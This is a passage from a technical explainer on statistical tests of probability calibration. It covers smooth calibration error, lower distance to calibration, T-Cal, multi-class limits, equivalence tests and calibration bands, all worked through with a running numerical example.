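- send the remaining surplus of 0.7 (0.2 from case 2, 0.4 from case 4 and 0.1 from case 5) to the hub, at a cost of 0.70.

The total is 0.76, the same as the weighted sum. The weights act as prices, and the limits on them mean that no shipment can raise the value of the goods by more than it costs. The weighted sum therefore can't exceed the cost of any shipping plan, so when the two are equal, both the weights and the plan are optimal.

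Cancelling a surplus against a shortage costs 2 per unit through the hub but at most 1 along the path, so the optimal plan uses the hub only for the net residual. The smooth error is therefore the overall gap between the event rate and the average prediction, plus the cost of cancelling the remaining residuals along the path.

### Solving the flow problem case by case

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by building up the solutions to smaller ones. Here the smaller problem is to settle only the first i cases. Let z be the amount that case i ships to case i + 1, which is negative if the goods move the other way. Let rᵢ be the residual of case i, and cᵢ the distance to the next prediction. The lowest cost of settling the first i cases is then

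$$A_i(z) = c_i|z| + \min_{w}\Big(\,|r_i + w - z| + A_{i-1}(w)\Big)$$

where w is the amount that case i − 1 shipped to case i. The term |rᵢ + w − z| is whatever case i has left over and must exchange with the hub.

Each Aᵢ is a convex function made of straight pieces, so a computer needs to store only the kinks and the slopes between them. Three steps lead from one function to the next:

1. Replace slopes below −1 with −1 and slopes above 1 with 1, since the hub handles any amount at a cost of 1 per unit.
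2. Shift all the kinks by the residual of the new case.
3. Add a kink at zero, lower the slopes to its left by cᵢ and raise those to its right by cᵢ.

| After case | Kinks | Slopes, from left to right | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1, 0 | −1.2, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.02 at z = −0.1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.6, 0.7 | −1.1, −0.9, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.08 at z = 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.3 | −1.2, −1.1, −0.7, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.12 at z = 0.2 |
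| 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | −1.3, −0.7, −0.4, 1.3 | 0.30 at z = 0.6 |

Case 5 has no neighbour to its right, so its residual and anything it receives must go to the hub, which adds |0.1 + z| to the total. The total is lowest at z = 0, where the first four cases contribute 0.66 and the fifth contributes 0.10, which again gives 0.76.

A function can have about as many kinks as there are cases so far, so updating every slope at every case would take on the order of n² steps for n cases. Hu and colleagues store the slopes in a segment tree, a branching structure in which one entry can change a whole range of slopes, so each change takes about log n steps. For each case, finding where the slopes pass −1 and 1 takes about log n look-ups of log n steps each, so the total is on the order of n log² n. For 32,768 cases, that is about 7 million steps instead of a billion.

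An earlier version of the work, *Testing Calibration in Subquadratic Time* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2024), solved the linear program only approximately and took on the order of n^1.5 log n steps.

### Run times

Hu and colleagues timed four ways to compute the smooth error on data from the running example, using a 2018 laptop. CVXPY is a general-purpose Python optimisation tool, and Gurobi is a commercial package with a solver for flow problems. PyPy is a faster way to run Python programs. The times are in seconds, averaged over ten runs.

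| Cases | CVXPY, linear program | Gurobi, flow problem | Hu and colleagues, plain Python | Hu and colleagues, PyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.063 | 0.177 | 0.079 |
| 2,048 | 0.370 | 0.179 | 0.389 | 0.115 |
| 8,192 | 6.51 | 0.539 | 2.01 | 0.307 |
| 32,768 | 245 | 3.19 | 10.6 | 2.05 |

The methods' answers differed by at most a billionth, so the choice of method affects only the run time. If the run time grows as the theory predicts, the PyPy version would need about two minutes for a million cases. Gurobi is nearly as fast at 32,768 cases, so anyone who already has a good flow solver can get most of the speedup by rewriting the problem as a flow problem.

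### The slower solver for the lower distance

The lower distance needs a larger linear program. The analyst sets a fine grid of possible predictions from 0 to 1, and the program finds how much of each case to move to each grid value, possibly splitting cases, to minimise the average distance moved. The share of events at each grid value must equal that value, so events must make up 30% of whatever ends up at 0.3.

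For the five cases, the best plan is:

| New prediction | What moves there |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | all of case 1 and 3/7 of case 2 |
| 0.4 | 4/7 of case 2 and 6/7 of case 3 |
| 0.6 | 1/7 of case 3 and 3/14 of case 4 |
| 1 | 11/14 of case 4 and all of case 5 |

Nothing moves down, so the average distance moved equals the gap of 0.14 between the event rate and the average prediction. No plan can have an average distance smaller than that gap, so the lower distance of this sample is 0.14, slightly less than the smooth error of 0.152.

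With 10,000 cases and limits of 0.02 and 0.04, the grid that Hu and colleagues use has about 600 values, so the program has about 6 million amounts to set, compared with 10,000 weights for the smooth error. Their solver allows a plan to break the rules with a penalty, then repairs it. If a grid value has too many non-events, for example, the repair moves the excess to a prediction of 0, where non-events are always calibrated. They prove that the repair never increases the objective by more than the penalty it removes, so the penalised problem has the same optimum as the original.

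The solver takes on the order of n log n/(R − A)² steps, where A and R are the acceptance and rejection limits. Ignoring constants, that is nearly 200 times as many as for the smooth error in this example. Hu and colleagues report no run times for this solver. Their experiments computed the lower distance with CVXPY, whose results became unstable above 512 cases.

The smooth error often settles the question without the slower solver. The lower distance is at most twice the smooth error, and at least as large as both half the smooth error and the overall gap between events and predictions. With a cut-off of 0.03, a sample with a smooth error below 0.015 must pass, and one with an overall gap above 0.03 must fail. The running example is a large sample with a smooth error close to 0.01, so it passes. The slower solver is worth running when the result falls between these bounds, which is most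 likely if the two limits are less than a factor of four apart.

### What the experiments found

In their first experiment, Hu and colleagues used the running example, which has a true distance of 0.01. They ran calibration testers with rejection limits of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1 on 100 random samples of each size. A tester accepted the model if the measured error was at most half its rejection limit. The table gives the smallest limit at which most of the 100 samples passed.

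| Cases | Smooth error | Lower distance | Convolved ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 129 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 257 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 513 | 0.03 | – | 0.07 |
| 1,025 | 0.01 | – | 0.05 |
| 2,049 | 0.01 | – | 0.03 |

Convolved ECE adds random noise to the predictions before computing the expected calibration error, and uses the data to set the amount of noise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the smooth error and the lower distance indicate the true error more reliably, since their estimates get close to 0.01 with fewer cases.

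These numbers do not fit the stated rule. With a rejection limit of 0.01, the tester accepts only if the measured error is at most 0.005. Both the smooth error and the lower distance are at least as large as the overall gap between the event rate and the average prediction. In samples from the running example, that gap is 0.005 or less only about 24% of the time with 2,049 cases and 11% of the time with 129, so most samples can't have passed. A cut-off of 0.01 doesn't fit either, because fewer than half the samples could pass at any of these sizes.

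A calibration tester with a limit of 0.01 should reject this model, whose distance is exactly 0.01. Under the stated rule, the smooth error column should settle at 0.03 in large samples, because 0.03 is the smallest limit whose half exceeds 0.01. Hu and colleagues have published their code, which should show what rule produced the table. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the table is weak evidence about how many cases each measure needs.

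The second experiment evaluated DenseNet40, a neural network, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The researchers compared the network's original predictions with two versions, one corrected by isotonic regression and the other by temperature scaling. Isotonic regression replaces each prediction with its value on a non-decreasing curve fitted to the outcomes, and temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single constant.

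| Predictions | Smooth error, median of 20 samples of 256 |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.227 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.215 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.154 |

Temperature scaling worked best, which agrees with earlier research that used binned ECE. But sampling noise alone would typically give even a perfectly calibrated model a smooth error of about 0.02 with 256 cases, if its predictions were spread like those in the running example. The difference of 0.012 between the first two rows is about one standard error, so it does not show that isotonic regression helped.

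Noise can't explain the third row, though. The ECE is never smaller than the smooth error, so the network would still be off by well over ten percentage points on average after temperature scaling, which is a lot for corrected predictions. Using all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-100 test set would have cut the noise to about a sixth, and the new solver needs less than a second for that many.

### Setting the cut-off

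Hu and colleagues use different cut-offs in different places. In their proof for the plain calibration tester, they accept a model if its smooth error is at most a quarter of the rejection limit, not half as in the experiments. An analyst can instead find a cut-off for a particular set of predictions by simulation:

1. Keep the predictions and draw a new outcome for each case, with the predicted probability.
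2. Compute the smooth error of the simulated data.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile as the cut-off.

This is a test of exact calibration at the 5% level. Drawing the outcomes with probabilities that differ from the predictions by a chosen tolerance builds that tolerance into the test. The table gives approximate cut-offs for predictions spread like those in the running example, and how often the test would reject the example's model at each cut-off.

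| Cases | Cut-off, exact calibration | Running example rejected | Cut-off, tolerance of 0.02 | Running example rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 11% | 0.041 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 67% | 0.027 | under 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.0026 | over 99.99% | 0.022 | under 0.01% |

The second cut-off assumes that all predictions are off by the same amount in the same direction. Other kinds of miscalibration can produce a larger smooth error at the same distance, as in the earlier comparison of two models. An analyst who expects them should simulate them as well and use the highest cut-off.

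The bootstrap doesn't require assumptions about the type of error. The analyst draws n cases from the sample with replacement and computes the smooth error, repeats this many times, and rejects the model if the 5th percentile of these errors is above the tolerance. This works best when the error is well above zero. Near zero, the bootstrap overstates the error because resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the data. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bootstrap errors are typically about 40% larger than the error measured in a sample.

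Both methods assume independent cases. If the data contain several forecasts for the same day or several records for the same patient, the bootstrap should resample whole days or patients.

Speed matters because each cut-off needs about a thousand calculations. With 32,768 cases, the PyPy version would take a little over half an hour on the 2018 laptop, and CVXPY would take nearly three days.

### Software

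The code of Hu and colleagues is on GitHub in the repository Testing-Calibration-in-Nearly-Linear-Time. Other packages use similar names for different quantities. For example, TorchUncertainty's SmoothCalibrationError metric (*Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.calibration.smooth_calibration_error*) smooths the data with a bell-shaped kernel instead of solving the linear program, so its values aren't comparable with the cut-offs above. The Python package relplot also uses kernel smoothing, and draws a reliability diagram with its estimate.

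*Package 'probcal'* (Marinho, 2026) describes an R package that provides bias-corrected calibration errors, bootstrap confidence intervals and a kernel-based calibration test. JuliaHub's *CalibrationTests.jl* describes calibration tests for Julia, with interfaces for Python and R. The kernel tests in both packages have exact calibration as their null hypothesis.

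## Tests based on expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is a natural quantity to test because it limits how much any user can lose by trusting the predictions. But a test of the ECE works only if the calibration curve is smooth. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) works out how smooth the curve has to be and how small an error a test can then detect. The null hypothesis is exact calibration, and the alternative is that the ECE is at least some threshold, which shrinks as the sample grows.

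They use the square root of the average squared gap. In the running example, the average squared gap is 0.0001, so its square root is 0.01. Their definition adds the errors for events and non-events, which doubles the average squared gap, but the numbers below include only the errors for events.

### The test statistic

T-Cal sorts the cases into bins of equal width. If r is a case's residual (outcome minus prediction) and N is the number of cases in a bin, the statistic is

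$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{bins}} \frac{1}{N}\left[\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i r_i^2\right]$$

Squaring the sum produces every squared residual and the product of every pair of residuals. Subtracting the squares leaves only the products. If the model is calibrated, the residuals of two different cases are independent and average zero, so T averages zero. If every prediction is off by 0.01, each product averages 0.0001, and so does T, though T averages slightly less when bins hold few cases.

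The five cases used earlier to compute the smooth error have residuals of −0.1, 0.7 and −0.4 for predictions below 0.5, and 0.4 and 0.1 for predictions above. With two bins, the residuals in the first sum to 0.2 and their squares sum to 0.66, so the first bin contributes (0.2² − 0.66)/3 = −0.207. The second contributes (0.5² − 0.17)/2 = 0.04. Dividing the total by 5 gives T = −0.033, and a negative T is no evidence of miscalibration. Without subtracting the sums of squares, the result would be 0.028.

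### Why the subtraction matters

Without the correction, chance alone makes the statistic positive. For a calibrated model with predictions spread like those in the running example, the uncorrected statistic averages about 0.17 times the number of bins divided by the number of cases. With ten bins and 1,000 cases, that is 0.0017, or 17 times the squared error in the running example.

Raising the critical value to allow for this bias is not enough, because the bias changes when the model is miscalibrated. Suppose a bin holds 50 cases with a prediction of 90% and a true rate of 91%. Outcomes at 91% vary less than outcomes at 90%, so before the division by n, the bin contributes 0.0869 on average to the uncorrected statistic, compared with 0.0900 for a calibrated model. The miscalibrated model therefore gets a slightly better score than the calibrated one. With the subtraction, the average is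 0.0049 for the miscalibrated model and 0 for the calibrated one, so the calibrated model correctly scores better. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic has the same weakness when its groups are small, since this bin would add 0.97 to it on average instead of 1.

Lee and colleagues built a model of this kind. The true rates are lower than its predictions when it predicts 25% to 50%, and higher when it predicts 50% to 75%. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 10,000 cases each, the uncorrected statistic was lower on average for the miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one. They note that a different number of bins can avoid this reversal.

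### Curves that no test can detect

Lee and colleagues also proved that some badly calibrated models are undetectable. For predictions v between 1/4 and 3/4, they set the true event rate to

$$v + \sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{3}}\;\sin\!\big(2\pi f (v - \tfrac14)\big)$$

where f is the number of waves per unit of prediction. Outside that range, the predictions are exactly right. Near a prediction of 50%, the true rate swings between 21% and 79%. The ECE is about 0.09 whatever the value of f.

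Suppose f is a million and the sample has 1,000 cases. Neighbouring predictions are typically about 0.001 apart, and a thousand waves fit between them, so the outcome at one prediction gives practically no information about the true rate at the next. The event rate averages out to the prediction over a single wave, so the outcomes look like those of a calibrated model.

The proof picks f at random from a list of whole numbers and shows that, if the list is long enough, no test can tell the resulting samples from calibrated ones. The list's length grows in proportion to (13/12)ⁿ, which is about 3,000 for n = 100 cases. Because a long enough list exists for every sample size, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate must miss some of these curves at least 95% of the time, so on those curves it does no better than rejecting 5% of models at random.

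The lower distance to calibration avoids this problem because it is close to zero for such a model. With 1,000 waves per unit, moving each prediction by less than 0.001 is enough to cancel the errors. Hu and colleagues cite the impossibility result as a reason to test the distance instead of the ECE.

### Smoothness, bins and the smallest detectable error

To rule out fast waves in the gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal, Lee and colleagues assume that the gap is Hölder continuous with exponent s. For s up to 1, the gap can change by at most a constant times |u − v|ˢ between predictions u and v. Setting s = 1 limits the gap's slope, and s = 2 limits how fast that slope can change. The running example has a constant gap, so it satisfies the assumption for every s.

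The assumption determines how many bins to use:

1. With m bins, an error can hide from the test by changing sign within a bin. A smooth gap that does this can't be larger than about m⁻ˢ.
2. T has random variation of about √m/n, so the test can detect an average squared gap of about that size.
3. The best number of bins makes the two limits equal, so that m⁻²ˢ = √m/n. This gives m = n^(2/(4s+1)) bins and a smallest detectable error of about n^(−2s/(4s+1)).

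| Smoothness | Bins, 10,000 cases | Bins, 100,000 cases | Detectable error, 10,000 cases | Detectable error, 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 464 | 2,154 | 0.046 | 0.022 |
| s = 1 | 39 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| s = 2 | 7 | 12 | 0.017 | 0.006 |

The last two columns leave out a constant factor, which depends on the slope limit, the error rates and the distribution of predictions, so their values are useful mainly for comparison. With s = 1, ten times as many cases reduce the smallest detectable error by a factor of 2.5. For a test that estimates a single number, such as the calibration intercept, the factor is 3.2. Lee and colleagues proved that no test can beat these rates by more than a constant factor if it has to work for every curve with the given smoothness.

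Nobody can check the smoothness assumption from the data. Lee and colleagues consider it plausible for neural networks on data with little noise, and expect it to fail for decision trees and random forests trained on discrete features. The false-alarm rate does not depend on the assumption, but if it fails, the test may miss large errors.

### Scanning several bin widths

An analyst who doesn't know s can use the adaptive version of T-Cal, which runs the test with 2, 4, 8 bins and so on, and rejects calibration if any of these tests does. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each test uses a level of 5% divided by the number of tests. With 10,000 cases there are 24 tests, each at a level of about 0.2%. The last test uses nearly 17 million bins, so only about three pairs of cases would share a bin. The number of bins goes this high because very rough curves need very narrow bins.

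In theory, not knowing s weakens the test only slightly. With s = 1, the smallest error that the adaptive test is guaranteed to detect is about 1.6 times as large as when s is known, at either sample size in the table and again ignoring constants. The critical values in the proofs are conservative, so Lee and colleagues recommend simulating them, much as described earlier for the smooth error, but with resampled predictions.

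### Simulated power

Lee and colleagues measured power on simulated samples of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 cases from models whose calibration curves have many narrow bumps, alternately above and below the diagonal. They compared T-Cal with a test of the binned ECE that uses a fixed number of bins, and with a joint test of the calibration intercept and slope. T-Cal missed the fewest miscalibrated models. The other two tests barely improved with more data, because errors of opposite sign cancelled inside their bins or along their fitted line. Squaring the gaps gave more power than taking absolute values, and the subtraction increased it further.

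T-Cal, which adds bins as the sample grows, is well suited to these curves. The simpler tests have more power when the error has the same sign everywhere. In the running example with 10,000 cases, the intercept test has 68% power, while T-Cal with 39 bins has about 15%.

Lee and colleagues also tried testing calibration by comparing two samples. They keep the real outcomes in half the data and simulate outcomes from the predictions in the other half. If the model is calibrated, the cases with events should have the same distribution of predictions in both halves. This test has the same theoretical rate as T-Cal, but it had much less power in simulations with 20,000 cases because it discards half the real outcomes.

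### Image classifiers

Lee and colleagues applied the adaptive test to nine neural networks for image recognition, all designed in the 2010s, on the data sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They tested only each network's confidence that its first choice of label was right. The test rejected calibration for all nine networks in their original form, with estimated ECEs from 2.0% to 15.2%.

They then recalibrated each network on part of the images and tested it on the rest. The table covers Platt scaling, polynomial scaling and isotonic regression. T-Cal did not reject calibration for 11 of the 27 resulting models.

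| Data set | Images in the test | Models accepted | Largest ECE accepted | Smallest ECE rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 2 of 9 | 1.13% | 0.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8,000 | 6 of 9 | 1.84% | 1.69% |
| ImageNet | 40,000 | 3 of 9 | 0.71% | 0.63% |

The ECE estimates use 15 bins and include noise. If the confidence values were spread evenly over the bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average estimate of about 1.4% with 8,000 images and 0.6% with 40,000. The estimates for the accepted CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models are close to those figures, so ranking these models by estimated ECE would mostly reflect noise.

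The table also shows the effect of sample size. On ImageNet, the test rejected a model with an estimated ECE of 0.63%, while on CIFAR-100 it accepted one with 1.84%. The CIFAR-100 model may well have the larger true error, but it was tested on a fifth as many images, which makes an error harder to detect. CIFAR-10 is an exception, probably because its networks are nearly certain about most images, and outcomes vary little when the probability is near 100%.

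Some of the 16 rejections may be false alarms. Lee and colleagues describe using the upper 5% point of the simulated statistics for each number of bins. If they didn't also divide the 5% among the tests, as the theory requires, a perfectly calibrated model would fail more than 5% of the time.

### T-Cal and the large-sample problem

T-Cal's null hypothesis is still exact calibration, so its power to detect a fixed small error approaches 100% as the sample grows. The table gives its approximate power against the running example at the 5% level, using the number of bins for s = 1.

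| Cases | Bins | Power, T-Cal | Power, Hosmer-Lemeshow with ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 6% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 39 | 15% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

T-Cal also rejects this model, but at a larger sample size than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test does, partly because it uses more bins, which add noise, and partly because it gives no extra weight to errors near 0 and 1.

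Lee and colleagues don't expect a model trained on finite data to be perfectly calibrated, and they extend the test to a null hypothesis of "small enough" error. However, the error they allow is a constant times the smallest detectable error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With s = 1 and a constant of 1, the allowance is 2.5 percentage points at 10,000 cases, 1 point at 100,000 and 0.4 points at a million. The running example would be well within the allowance at 10,000 cases and well outside it at a million.

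As with the smooth error, an analyst can give T a fixed tolerance by simulating outcomes with an error of the accepted size. With 100,000 cases, 100 bins and a uniform error of two points, the 5% cut-off is about 0.0005. T averages 0.0001 for the running example, which would almost always pass, and 0.001 for the earlier model with a ten-point error in a tenth of patients, which would almost always fail. An analyst concerned about large errors in a small range of predictions might therefore prefer T.

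Lee and colleagues suggest that when T-Cal does not reject a classifier, one may treat it as calibrated until contrary evidence appears. But at 10,000 cases, T-Cal would fail to detect the miscalibration in the running example about 85% of the time.

### Convolved and interval versions of ECE

Tests based on convolved ECE (which adds noise to the predictions) or interval ECE (the binned error plus the bin width) require no smoothness assumption, but they need more data than tests based on the lower distance to calibration. Hu and colleagues proved that a test with rejection limit ε needs at least on the order of 1/ε^2.5 cases if it uses interval ECE with randomly placed bins. The bound for convolved ECE is lower by a small logarithmic factor. A test based on the lower distance needs only on the order of 1/ε² cases.

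The proof uses predictions that take t equally common values, evenly spaced between 1/3 and 2/3. In one population, every prediction equals the true rate. In the other, a coin flip for each value decides whether the true rate is above or below the prediction by an amount a. A tester that doesn't know the coin flips can only check whether cases with the same prediction tend to miss in the same direction. Averaged over all pairs of such cases in a sample of n, the signal is a² and the noise is about √t/n, so the tester needs on the order of √t/a² cases.

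For interval ECE, they set both the error a and the spacing between values to about ε, so there are about 1/(3ε) values, which gives the exponent of 2.5. T-Cal has the same rate when s = 1, because an error that alternates from one value to the next has a limited slope if the spacing between values is about the size of the error.

At ε = 0.01 there are 33 values, about one percentage point apart, and the proof gives a minimum of about 10,300 cases. For the lower distance, the coin argument gives a minimum of about 890. At ε = 0.001 the two minimums are about 3.3 million and 89,000. Real tests need more cases than these minimums.

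The lower distance is easier to test because many neighbouring errors in these models cancel when the predictions move slightly. The models therefore fall below the rejection limit, so the test doesn't have to reject them.

The proof for convolved ECE has much looser constants. At ε = 0.01 its construction gives no minimum sample size, and at ε = 0.001 it requires only about 46 cases. The proof shows how the required sample size grows as ε shrinks, but it isn't useful for planning a study.

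### More than two classes

A classifier with k classes gives each case a list of k probabilities. Full, or canonical, calibration requires that among cases with the same list, each class's frequency matches its listed probability. T-Cal can test this, but the smallest error it can detect grows with k and is about n^(−2s/(4s+k−1)). The table shows how many cases T-Cal needs to detect an error of 0.1 when s = 1, ignoring constants.

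| Classes | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 320 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 3.2 million |
| 100 | about 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Testing the distance to calibration also takes many cases when there are many classes. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, proved that for large enough k, a tester with rejection limit α needs at least (c/α)^((k−1)/2) cases, where c is a fixed constant.

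Their argument compares two populations that share a huge set of widely separated lists of predicted probabilities. In the first, each outcome is drawn at random with the probabilities in its list. In the second, every list has one fixed outcome, drawn once with those probabilities, so the model is far from calibrated. The two populations can't be told apart until some list appears twice in the sample, which by the birthday paradox takes a number of cases on the order of the square root of the number of lists.

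With two classes, the lists of predicted probabilities lie along a line, so only a few can all be far from one another. With 100 classes and probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, there are about 4 × 10¹³ possible lists. If all were equally common, a sample would need nearly 8 million cases to have a 50% chance of containing the same list twice.

Weaker definitions are much easier to test. Class-wise calibration checks the probability of each class separately, and confidence calibration checks only the probability of the top choice, as in the T-Cal experiments. But a model can pass a class-wise check and still be wrong about combinations of classes, which Gopalan and colleagues illustrate with cats and dogs. The invented numbers below show how this can happen with four equally common lists.

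| Predicted cat, dog, car, tree | True frequencies | Predicted animal | True animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 40% | 30%, 30%, 0%, 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 20%, 40%, 20%, 20% | 10%, 50%, 20%, 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 50%, 10%, 20%, 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 40%, 40%, 20%, 0% | 30%, 30%, 40%, 0% | 80% | 60% |

Among the images with a predicted 20% chance of being a cat, 20% are cats, and the predictions for every other class are also calibrated at every value. Yet the predicted chance of an animal is 20 points too low in the first row and 20 points too high in the last.

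Gopalan and colleagues propose projected smooth calibration as a compromise. It requires a small smooth calibration error for every group of classes, such as all animals. For a fixed limit α on that error, the number of cases needed grows as a power of the number of classes k instead of exponentially, but the exponent increases in proportion to 1/α. With hundreds of classes, the test is practical only when α is large. An analyst interested in only a few groups can instead add up the predicted probabilities within each group and test each sum as a yes-or-no prediction, correcting for the number of tests.

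## Showing that a model is calibrated well enough

A clinic deciding whether to use a model wants evidence that its calibration error is small. Tests of exact calibration and the modified Hosmer-Lemeshow test don't provide it, because a model can pass them just because the sample is too small. A test with reversed hypotheses starts from the null hypothesis that the error exceeds the tolerance, so a model passes only if the data show that its error is within the tolerance.

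### From approximate to reversed hypotheses

Hodges and Lehmann's *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* (1954, reprinted 2012) modifies several standard tests, including the chi-square test of goodness of fit, to apply their idea of testing only for differences that matter. The modified t-test, for example, tests the hypothesis that two means "do not differ by more than a stated amount". This keeps trivial differences from becoming significant just because the sample is large, but closeness is still the null hypothesis, so a small study will seldom reject it.

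Equivalence tests, which became popular in biostatistics, exchange the two hypotheses:

$$H_0: |\text{error}| \ge \text{tolerance} \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\text{error}| < \text{tolerance}$$

Rejecting the null hypothesis that a model's calibration error is at least the tolerance is evidence that the model is calibrated well enough. At the 5% significance level, the test has at most a 5% chance of approving a model whose error reaches the tolerance. With more data, a model with a small error below the tolerance is more likely to pass this test but more likely to fail a test of exact calibration.

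Wellek (2021), in *Testing for goodness rather than lack of fit of continuous probability distributions*, points out that textbooks usually recommend running the ordinary test at the 10% level instead of 5% and accepting the model if it passes. This doesn't control the risk of accepting a bad model. With 1,000 cases, the running example would pass a Hosmer-Lemeshow test at the 10% level about 86% of the time.

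Wellek's reversed test checks whether data follow a given continuous distribution. It uses a margin of 0.10 for the gap between the true and the assumed cumulative distribution. If the assumed distribution is exactly right, the test confirms the fit in 7% of samples with 10 observations, 29% with 50, 72% with 100 and 97% with 200.

A simple way to carry out a reversed test is to run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One has to show that the error is above the negative tolerance, and the other that it is below the positive tolerance. This is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the error lies entirely between these two limits, because a 90% interval leaves 5% outside each end.

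If the measure of error can't be negative, only the upper confidence limit matters. *Testing for goodness rather than lack of fit of an X–chromosomal SNP* applies this rule in genetics to check whether genotypes occur in the proportions that random mating would produce. A genetic variant passes if the upper 95% confidence limit on its distance from those proportions is below a margin. In data from 1,300 patients with blood clots and 1,300 controls, three of four variants passed. This test and an ordinary test of lack of fit fully agreed on only one of the four.

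### Approving the running example

The average error of a set of predictions is the observed event rate minus the average prediction. In the running example it is 0.01, and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.41/√n. The table shows the 90% interval when the estimate is exactly right, and how often the model would pass a reversed test with a tolerance of 0.02 or 0.005. The last column shows how often it passes the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test.

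| Cases | 90% interval, in percentage points | Approved, tolerance 0.02 | Approved, tolerance 0.005 | Passes Hosmer-Lemeshow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.1 to 3.1 | never | never | 92% |
| 5,000 | 0.05 to 1.95 | 53% | never | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 79% | never | 55% |
| 20,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 96% | 0.02% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.8 to 1.2 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With 1,000 cases, the interval is 4.3 points wide, too wide to fit within the 4-point range from −2 to 2, so even a perfectly calibrated model could not be approved. With a tolerance of 0.005, approval requires at least about 18,000 cases.

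Under the stricter tolerance of 0.5 points, the model isn't approved at either of the larger sample sizes, but for different reasons. At 10,000 cases, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the error could be above or below the tolerance. At 100,000 cases, the whole interval is above 0.5 points, so the error is too large. A perfectly calibrated model would be approved about 97% of the time with 100,000 cases.

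The average error works here because the error has the same sign everywhere. Errors of opposite sign would cancel, so in general the reversed test needs a different measure. One option is Nattino and colleagues' ε, tested with the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic. Suppose the limit for ε is 0.057, twice its value in the running example. With 10,000 cases, the statistic for a model at that limit has a noncentrality of about 33 and falls below 24 only 5% of the time. A statistic below 24 is therefore evidence that ε is below the limit. The running example would pass this test about four times in five.

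The ordinary critical value is 18.3, so a statistic of 21 would correctly lead us to both reject exact calibration and conclude that the error is within the tolerance.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) proposes pass-or-fail checks for systems such as weather forecasters and robots, adding a tolerance without reversing the hypotheses. As in the modified Hosmer-Lemeshow test, the null hypothesis is that the error is within the tolerance, so a forecaster with little test data will tend to pass. The paper's opening example is a robot that drives off a cliff because it relies on a wrong estimate of its position. In such a case a false approval does far more harm than a false rejection, which is a reason to reverse the hypotheses.

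### A band around the whole calibration curve

An interval for the average error says nothing about any particular prediction. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, construct a calibration band, a lower limit L(x) and an upper limit U(x) for every prediction x, with the guarantee

$$\Pr\{L(x) \le p(x) \le U(x)\ \text{for all } x\} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

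where p(x) is the calibration curve and α is usually 0.05. If the band lies within the tolerance of the diagonal at every prediction, the analyst can conclude that the whole curve does too.

The construction assumes that the calibration curve never falls, so a higher prediction never means a lower true risk. It also requires independent cases.

1. Sort the cases by prediction and consider every block of consecutive cases, from single cases to the whole sample.
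2. Count the events in each block and compute exact binomial confidence limits for the event rate.
3. Apply the block's upper limit to its lowest prediction and to all predictions below that. Apply its lower limit to its highest prediction and to all predictions above that.
4. At each prediction, take the smallest of the upper limits that apply and the largest of the lower limits.

Suppose a block of 1,000 cases has predictions from 20% to 24%, and 230 events happen. Because the curve never falls, every case in the block has a true risk at least as high as a case predicted at 20%. The block therefore tends to have at least as many events as it would if all 1,000 cases had that lowest risk, so an upper limit computed from the block also holds for the true risk at 20%. By the same reasoning, the block's lower limit holds for the true risk at 24%.

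The limits must be corrected for the number of blocks. N distinct predictions give N(N + 1)/2 blocks with two limits each, so each limit may fail with probability at most α/(N² + N). For 1,000 distinct predictions and α = 0.05, that probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which puts the limits about 5.3 standard errors from the observed rate instead of the usual 1.6 for a one-sided limit. In the example, the corrected limits would be about 16% and 31%.

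The band is also slow to compute because there are so many blocks. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest using only blocks that start and end at multiples of 0.001, which keeps the guarantee. In their simulations, this made the band narrower, except where the curve was very steep.

### How many cases a band needs

The guarantee holds at any sample size, but Dimitriadis and colleagues say that the band needs at least 5,000 cases to be sensibly narrow. Even that is optimistic when predictions are spread over the whole range. Longer blocks of cases have less noise but cover a wider range of risks, so the block length has to balance the two. In the running example, the best block length gives a band that extends roughly 16 points to each side of the true curve at a prediction of 50% with 5,000 cases, 6 points with 100,000 and 3 points with a million.

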